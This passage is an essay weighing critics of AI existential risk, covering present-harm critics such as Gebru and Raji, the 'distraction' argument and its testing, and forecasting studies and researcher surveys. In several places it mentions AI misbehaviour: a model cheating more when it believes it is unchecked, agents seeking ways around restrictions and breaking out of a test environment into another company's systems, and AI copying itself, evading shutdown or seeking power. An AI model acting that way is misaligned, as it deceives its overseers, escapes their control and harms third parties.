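Suppose again that a model's score doubles from 40 to 80 percent, this time on a hard programming test. Belrose and Pope could say that training works well and should be as good at teaching values as it is at teaching code. Their critics could say that a better programmer is also better at finding loopholes and recognizing tests. The score alone supports neither side. The rate at which the model cheats when it has the chance would be more useful evidence. A drop from 4 percent of tasks with the old model to 1 percent with the new one would be encouraging for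 Belrose and Pope, and a rise to 8 percent would count against them. The worst result for them would be 1 percent in tests and 8 percent in tasks that the model believed nobody was checking, because training would then have taught it to behave better when it expected to be checked.

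## Critics focused on present harms

Present-harm critics usually start with harm that has already happened, such as a wrongful arrest, whereas LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Belrose and Pope all make predictions about systems that nobody has built yet. Many present-harm critics also think talk of extinction is overblown, and some think LLMs understand nothing, but their complaint about the arrest doesn't depend on either belief.

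### From the parrots paper to the pause letter

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors begin their account of the harms with pollution. They cite an estimate that an unusually compute-intensive way of developing a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They ask whether people in the Maldives, which will probably be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of large English models when nobody builds comparable ones for their own language, Dhivehi.

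They also argue that the people who write most of the internet aren't a fair sample of humanity, so a model trained on their text can pick up their prejudices and pass them on to its readers. Gebru still makes this argument. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she says that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is heavily biased.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the parrots paper, and several of the paper's authors objected. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper and had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that benefits the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms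 right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

In a joint statement at the end of that month, the paper's authors agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They blamed AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy it, not on powerful digital minds that might exist one day.

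Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objects that focusing on existential risk puts some people's safety above others'. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the danger to everyone else doesn't matter until then. Someone worried about extinction could answer that it would kill the least privileged too, and that worrying about it doesn't require anyone to delay dealing with bias. The two sides disagree about priorities, and neither position depends on AI progress having stalled.

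### A case of each harm

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, cite a biased algorithm for allocating hospital resources. It put healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, mostly at the expense of Black and lower-income people. In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, found a related bias in commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

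"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a case of surveillance in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

Labor conditions are easy to overlook because the workers are far from the customers. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

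Gebru's own career illustrates the concentration of power. According to Democracy Now!, Google fired her in 2020 for writing the parrots paper, although Google maintained that she had resigned. Companies that profit from AI conduct or fund much of the research on its dangers. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field is "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that its incentives should not come from corporations or the military. She also thinks these companies have too much influence over the law. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

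### Why the argument needs no forecast

None of these harms required human-level AI. The Facebook arrest happened in 2017, before GPT-2 existed. A mediocre machine can do serious damage if somebody with authority relies on it, as with the stocking frames in Merchant's history of the Luddites.

Better machines may do more damage. Suppose a state has a program that looks for benefit fraud. It wrongly accuses 2 percent of the 50,000 people it checks, or 1,000 people. A new version wrongly accuses only 0.5 percent, and the state is so pleased that it checks all 600,000 claimants:

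600,000 × 0.005 = 3,000

The error rate has fallen by three quarters, and the number of victims has tripled.

Some harms also grow because the technology works. A government can use accurate face recognition to follow protesters whom an inaccurate system would have lost. The parrots paper notes that people can extract personal information a model has memorized from its training text, and that larger models are more vulnerable to this. It also notes that more fluent translation can hide mistakes, since clumsy wording would have warned the reader.

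Progress will reduce other harms. A better translation system, for example, would have translated "good morning" correctly. How much damage AI does in ten years will depend partly on its capabilities, but nobody has to settle that question before compensating the people AI has already hurt.

Gebru applied this reasoning in September 2026 to reports of AI models going rogue. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, not whether it was ethical or sentient. She is right that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by describing its model as a disobedient employee. The comparison is less useful for engineering, because AI agents, unlike bridges, sometimes look for ways around their restrictions. But Gebru does take for granted that something went wrong.

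### When the harm is that AI does not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is harder to separate from capability denial. Its first sentence is "Deployed AI systems often do not work." Deborah Raji, the lead author, is a computer scientist at Berkeley who has audited commercial face recognition. She and her co-authors argue that critics focus too much on whether an AI product is fair or explainable and don't ask whether it works at all.

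One of their examples is MiDAS, the system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

Raji and colleagues started with a public database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes into four groups:

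- *Impossible tasks.* Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could infer criminality from a person's face. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, because a face doesn't contain this information.
- *Engineering failures.* Idaho developed a formula for limiting disability assistance after throwing out two thirds of its records, which were full of errors.
- *Failures after deployment.* Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
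- *Communication failures.* A start-up called ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work.

Whether a product works matters legally. If it works but harms some people, regulators have to weigh its benefits against that harm. If it doesn't work, they can often treat it like any other defective product, using the warranties that come with a sale or laws against deceptive advertising. Raji and colleagues acknowledge obstacles, including doubts about whether courts will count software as a product.

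Failures like these are compatible with rapid progress, because a government's benefits software may be nothing like the best AI in the world. MiDAS is evidence about Michigan's purchasing, not about what OpenAI can build. The 283 cases can't show how often AI fails, since the researchers selected them for having failed. Progress at the leading companies may even help to sell bad products. An official who has seen a chatbot write a working program is more likely to believe a salesman who says his AI can identify criminals by their faces.

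One passage does depend on a judgment about capabilities. Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature". They say this fear assumes that the industry can already get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the only difficulty is choosing a good one. This passage has aged worse than the rest of the paper, which they wrote five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

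The objection was also odd, because many risk-concerned writers fear systems that are good at something dangerous and don't reliably do what their makers tell them. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers has malfunctioned in much the same sense as a fraud detector that accuses innocent people. Yoshua Bengio, who takes existential risk seriously, chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which has a section on the risks of products that don't function as people expect.

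### Which of them also hold the autocomplete view

Bender and Hanna do, as their writing on capabilities makes clear. Gebru's position is close to theirs. She co-wrote the 2021 passage about stochastic parrots, and in October 2026 she was still complaining that executives market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". That remark is mainly about present ability, since a faulty system isn't necessarily mindless. Mitchell also co-wrote the 2021 passage, but her criticism of the pause letter doesn't rely on it.

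The others' arguments depend little on this view. Raji and colleagues do criticize language models, including one in Google's search engine that was asked what to do during a seizure and returned a list of things *not* to do. But they object that companies release such systems too early, an objection that would apply to any unreliable product. Buolamwini's best-known research is on face recognition, which doesn't involve predicting words. Whittaker's argument about the most privileged person would be the same if LLMs understood everything they wrote.

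### The distraction argument

Most of these critics believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm happening now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The argument returned to the press this autumn. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. In his podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) raised the possibility that the apocalyptic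 story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power.

The philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues put the argument into premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
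2. If it has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The criticism that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms does not imply that AI is weak or that extinction is unlikely. Similarly, epidemiologists could be right about a coming pandemic and still draw doctors away from today's patients.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect in the first premise exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. AI executives have a great deal of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians haven't neglected present harms. Gavin Newsom,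 the governor of California, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but grant that some distraction is possible. For example, removing prejudice from a training set may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a laboratory with limited staff might have to choose between the two problems.

One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but the evidence about politicians is weaker than it looks. Newsom signed a deepfake bill, but he might have signed others if nobody had been discussing extinction. California's legislators had also spent time on the bill he vetoed.

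### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five news items about AI as an existential threat, one read about its immediate harms, one read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite all the items from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

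Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines worked as expected on existential risk, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group:

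| Study | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes in the table supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger study in June. The only change that clearly survived the correction was the increase in February, which is the opposite of the effect the critics describe.

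Participants in the June study were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with, on both capability and likelihood. Campaigners have found a similar pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement.

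The experiment is limited because reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years. Rating scales also let a person give both extinction and bias a 9 for worry, so they don't measure how the two compete for space on a newspaper's front page.

Hoes was fairly careful about the result, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong writer concerned about AI risk was less careful, saying in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that Hoes checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". Hoes checked only part of that claim, which was whether headlines change what individuals report worrying about.

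### Money and law

Critics can reply that their argument was never mainly about surveys. Gebru accuses companies of capturing their regulators, which could happen even if every voter remained worried about bias. If an agency with ten investigators assigns six to test the newest models for dangerous abilities, it has four left to look into fraud detectors like Michigan's, whatever the public thinks.

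*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, counts the headline experiment as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

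The reply is reasonable, but to support it the critics would need to show that a funder or a legislature moved resources from present harms to existential risk, and that it wouldn't have cut those resources anyway. The laws that Swoboda and colleagues mention are modest evidence against such a shift. The trade-off may also be smaller than it appears, because some work addresses both present harms and existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing that damage would be worthwhile even to someone who cared only about extinction.

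### How separately the two communities work

Researchers who study existential risk from AI usually call their field AI safety, while those who study present harms tend to call theirs AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to find the relevant ones. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

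They drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had worked together. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Starting from a safety researcher, they could reach only 16.9 percent of ethics researchers within five links. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent, so the network's shape alone doesn't explain the separation.

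Roytburg and Miller also find that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a handful of people. But with shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9 percent. Most of the effect arises because a few prolific people connect almost any research network.

The fields also overlap more than the 83.1 percent suggests. In the network, 51 percent of authors counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. A single keyword from the other field was enough, but few of these people can be completely unaware of the other field's concerns.

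Roytburg and Miller suggest that the fields stay apart partly because ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of distraction, and safety researchers find many ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system. They don't test this explanation, and the separation could also come from differences in training, methods and employers.

Roytburg and Miller's counts of papers are relevant to the distraction argument, though. Ethics papers slightly outnumbered safety papers over a period in which extinction became a mainstream topic, so research on present harms hasn't disappeared. But the totals depend on which 12 conferences they chose, and two of those specialize in ethics. Co-authorship data also can't show whether the two fields were competing for the same grants.

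## What forecasting studies and surveys show about the disagreement

LeCun, Bender and Marcus rarely put probabilities on the same statements, so their views are hard to compare. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute got 22 less famous people to do this. Half thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other half thought the risk was serious. If skeptics deny that AI is advancing, they should forecast much less capable AI than the other group does.

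### Eight weeks of arguing

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls its method adversarial collaboration, which requires people who disagree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The 11 skeptics came from a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022, where each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. It started its search for them with recommendations from staff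 at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organizations including DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. AI could permanently take power from billions of people without meeting this definition, though Carlsmith would count that as a catastrophe.

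This work changed the forecasts little. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The skeptics had little to do with that decrease. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

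Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well either. After eight weeks together, everyone wrote down the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants wrote that the skeptics' best arguments were that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everybody is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people would notice dangerous AI in time to stop it. They didn't describe the skeptics as people who think AI is fake. The skeptics listed similar arguments, but also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous.

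One skeptic, "Eve" (the names are aliases), did sound a little like Bender, writing that "language models are just that: models of language". But Eve also listed AI's rapid development among the concerned side's best arguments, as did several other skeptics.

### The forecasts they shared, and the ones they didn't

The table gives each group's median answer to some of the main questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
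|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
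| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The top row is strong evidence against the portrayal. AI that beats people in more than 95 percent of cognitive domains is close to human-level AI, and the skeptics were about as confident as the concerned participants that it would arrive this century. The two-point difference is too small to be meaningful with 11 people in each group. Yet the concerned participants thought an existential catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely as the skeptics did.

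The next two rows show that the groups disagreed on some questions about capabilities. On growth, the highest answer from a skeptic was 11.2 percent and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15 percent, so the ranges didn't overlap. The groups' median dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart, and three skeptics answered "never".

In follow-up calls and written comments, the skeptics gave reasons for expecting such a long delay. They argued that even if AI can do 95 percent of cognitive work, the rest may include important jobs that still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots may take much longer to develop than software, and that an AI would need physical abilities to gain control over resources. The skeptics saw a 20.4 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group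 saw a 4 percent chance.

Some of these reasons are about what AI can do, while others resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that capability isn't power. The question is also ambiguous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covers people who let AI advisers run things on their behalf, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs. The 405-year gap therefore reflects more than disagreement about how fast machines will improve.

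Rosenberg and colleagues think four disagreements matter most: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society will respond. Only the first is mainly about AI's general abilities, and it concerns AI well past human level. A writer worried about AI risk could fairly accuse these skeptics of underestimating how quickly AI will go from matching people to far surpassing them, which is different from accusing them of not noticing that AI is improving.

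"Skeptic" also seems an odd name for some of them, given the last row. The very bad outcomes include human extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Several skeptics called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1 percent risk is high.

### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the matter in dispute, and the study mostly used questions that would have an answer by 2030. The institute gives an example of how a useful one works. A concerned participant puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a certain question has a 20 percent chance of resolving "yes". A yes would be good news and lower her forecast to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7. Weighted by how likely each answer is,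 these should average to her present forecast:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

They do. If they had averaged 22 percent, she would have had a reason to lower her forecast before getting the answer.

The same arithmetic limits how much a consistent skeptic can expect their forecast to change. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The researchers therefore judged each question by how much the answer would change a forecast, how likely that answer was, and how much the person had left to learn.

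Here are the median skeptic's answers on six of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it | Existential risk if it happens | Existential risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI coding" | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| "AI solving novel math problems" | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| An AI creates and deploys new AI software on its own | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
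| Developers disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group did to the coding milestone (70 percent against 65) and to novel mathematics (20 percent against 10). They gave lower probabilities to some other abilities, such as robotics (5 percent against 20). But learning the answers on coding and mathematics would not change the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe. Faster growth in the American economy was a weak crux for both sides, and so were academic articles and popular apps written entirely by AI.

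Benchmark results are therefore unlikely to persuade such skeptics. If a risk-concerned writer had told one of them in 2023 that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics within about three years, the skeptic might have been surprised, but the writer would still have had to explain why a machine that proves theorems would want to kill anyone, or be able to. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but a skeptic who answered as these did in 2023 would have had little reason to change their risk forecast.

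Evidence of dangerous behavior would raise skeptics' forecasts more. If METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild", the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold. The Hugging Face hack is closer to such a finding than any exam score, although breaking into one company doesn't establish all three abilities. One skeptic, "James", said in advance that the finding might not impress him, because the models might barely have these abilities and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

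Even the strong cruxes provided little information in absolute terms. The question about disabling a power-seeking AI ranked fourth for skeptics among questions that will be settled by 2030, but it offered the median skeptic only 0.04 percent as much information as the most informative question possible, one that would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe. A skeptic whose forecast rose tenfold to 1 percent would also still be far below 20 percent.

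The question about METR's findings was also the best one for bringing the two sides closer together, but its answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. Most of that change would come from the concerned participants, who will worry less if testers have found nothing of the kind by 2030.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics wanted to know what superforecasters would think, and concerned participants wanted to know the views of a few well-known alignment researchers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would make no difference to them if those researchers halved their risk estimates. Quoting worried safety researchers may therefore be no better at persuading skeptics than citing test scores.

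### How representative the skeptics were

The study is good evidence that the portrayal is false of some thoughtful skeptics, but it can't show how many skeptics the portrayal fits. Eleven people is a tiny sample, and most were superforecasters, whose job in a tournament is to weigh evidence on both sides, so they may not resemble critics who write books against AI. The institute also picked people who had given good reasons for their forecasts and seemed easy to work with, which probably excluded anyone who had simply written that AI is a fad.

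Some participants in the 2022 tournament did largely dismiss recent AI progress. Peter McCluskey, who also took part, wrote afterward that he had mostly forgotten "the existence of smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype". The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of those people may have changed their minds since. The 2023 forecasts are also old, and there is little evidence about how accurate anyone's forecasts are over periods as long as the rest of the century.

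*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the 2022 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, superforecasters did worse than experts. They had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that later happened, compared with 24.6 percent from experts, according to *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, an entry in the online reference work Longterm Wiki. Another entry, *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025.

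This gives some support to a milder version of the portrayal, in which skeptics recognize progress but expect too little of it. The averages slightly exaggerate the case because they include only advances that happened. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to every advance anyone had thought of would score very well by this measure. The experts also forecast poorly, with a median date of 2030 for the gold medal, compared with 2035 for the superforecasters.

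Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 also tended to predict slower improvement on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI points out that these views don't have to go together, since a person can expect high scores soon and still think that human-level AI requires much more. Doubts about timing and doubts about near-term progress often occur together, which may be one reason people confuse them.

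### What AI researchers think

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed people who work on AI, including many who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. This definition sets a standard above human level for research but doesn't cover other abilities.

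Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who viewed AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who viewed it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The beliefs that formed the clusters were about goals and control, and did not include whether existing methods can produce AGI.

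Capabilities still mattered to many respondents, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field found that agreement with this claim about timing correlated strongly with other beliefs.

In one survey, only 27 percent of respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and about 76 percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. If doubting that LLMs will lead to AGI meant denying that AI capabilities are advancing, most AI researchers in these surveys would be denying it.

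In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 27 percent thought existing paradigms were enough to reach AGI. At least half of the respondents therefore thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing paradigms lead to AGI, a position similar to Gary Marcus's.

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21 percent of respondents were reasonably familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't know the term.

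These are only correlations, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn such terms. Field also had respondents read a short article, usually a warning about dangerous technology, and their opinions barely changed. The 2023 study gives stronger reason for doubt, because its skeptics learned the arguments and remained skeptical.

Another weakness of the survey is that nine out of ten people who received the email didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. The group of safety researchers had about ten people at most, so its averages are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think. Everyone also answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

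### Whether skeptics have moved since

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a much larger Forecasting Research Institute project, known as LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public take part. LEAP doesn't follow the 11 skeptics from 2023, but most of them were superforecasters, a group it does survey.

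In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards, a technology of the decade, at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' increase was about twice as large and brought them close to the experts' 2025 average.

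Most experts and superforecasters (74 percent) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but the superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". This shift fits 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review in which every group of forecasters had moved its estimates for AGI earlier in recent years.

The median date for AGI in the 2026 survey was 2050. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that can outperform even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panelists were predicting when more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists, so they also had to guess how others would judge the evidence. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute revised its first report because of an error involving one, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

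In another survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62 percent. The panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. An event like that is far smaller than an existential catastrophe, so people can expect one without expecting the other and not contradict themselves.

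The published highlights give only experts' medians for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100. The median is 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly, so the experts do think progress matters to the risk. "Rapid" here means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a much bigger change than passing a test in coding or mathematics. That difference may explain the apparent conflict with the weak cruxes of 2023.

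These results suggest that superforecasters now expect more from AI than they did in 2025, but they don't show whether superforecasters have become more afraid of extinction. The 2023 study is a reason not to assume they have, because most of its skeptics could imagine great progress in AI's abilities without raising their estimates of existential risk by much.

### What the public expects

The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that experts expected much faster AI progress than the public panel did, while experts and superforecasters differed little. In the nine months when the superforecasters' average on Silver's scale rose by 0.39, the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The public's median estimate of the chance of a major harm event by 2050 was 35 percent, half the superforecasters' figure.

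These low expectations don't amount to denying that AI capabilities are advancing. A score of 7.25 puts AI slightly above credit cards, which changed how most people pay for things. Someone who thought AI was a trick that would soon be forgotten would choose a much lower level. A minority may still think that, since 7.25 is an average. Many of the panel's members were also active participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but this can't correct for their being more interested in forecasting than most people.

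The LEAP results fit what the PauseAI volunteer hears on the street, but they too are predictions, which don't show how familiar people are with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might still expect AI to matter about as much as credit cards, and someone who has never tried one might predict an upheaval because of the news coverage.

To find out how much of the public denies that AI capabilities are advancing, a pollster would have to ask different questions, such as whether AI systems have improved in the past year and whether they can now do particular tasks, like writing a working program. To compare the public with published skeptics, the pollster would also have to ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is, and why.
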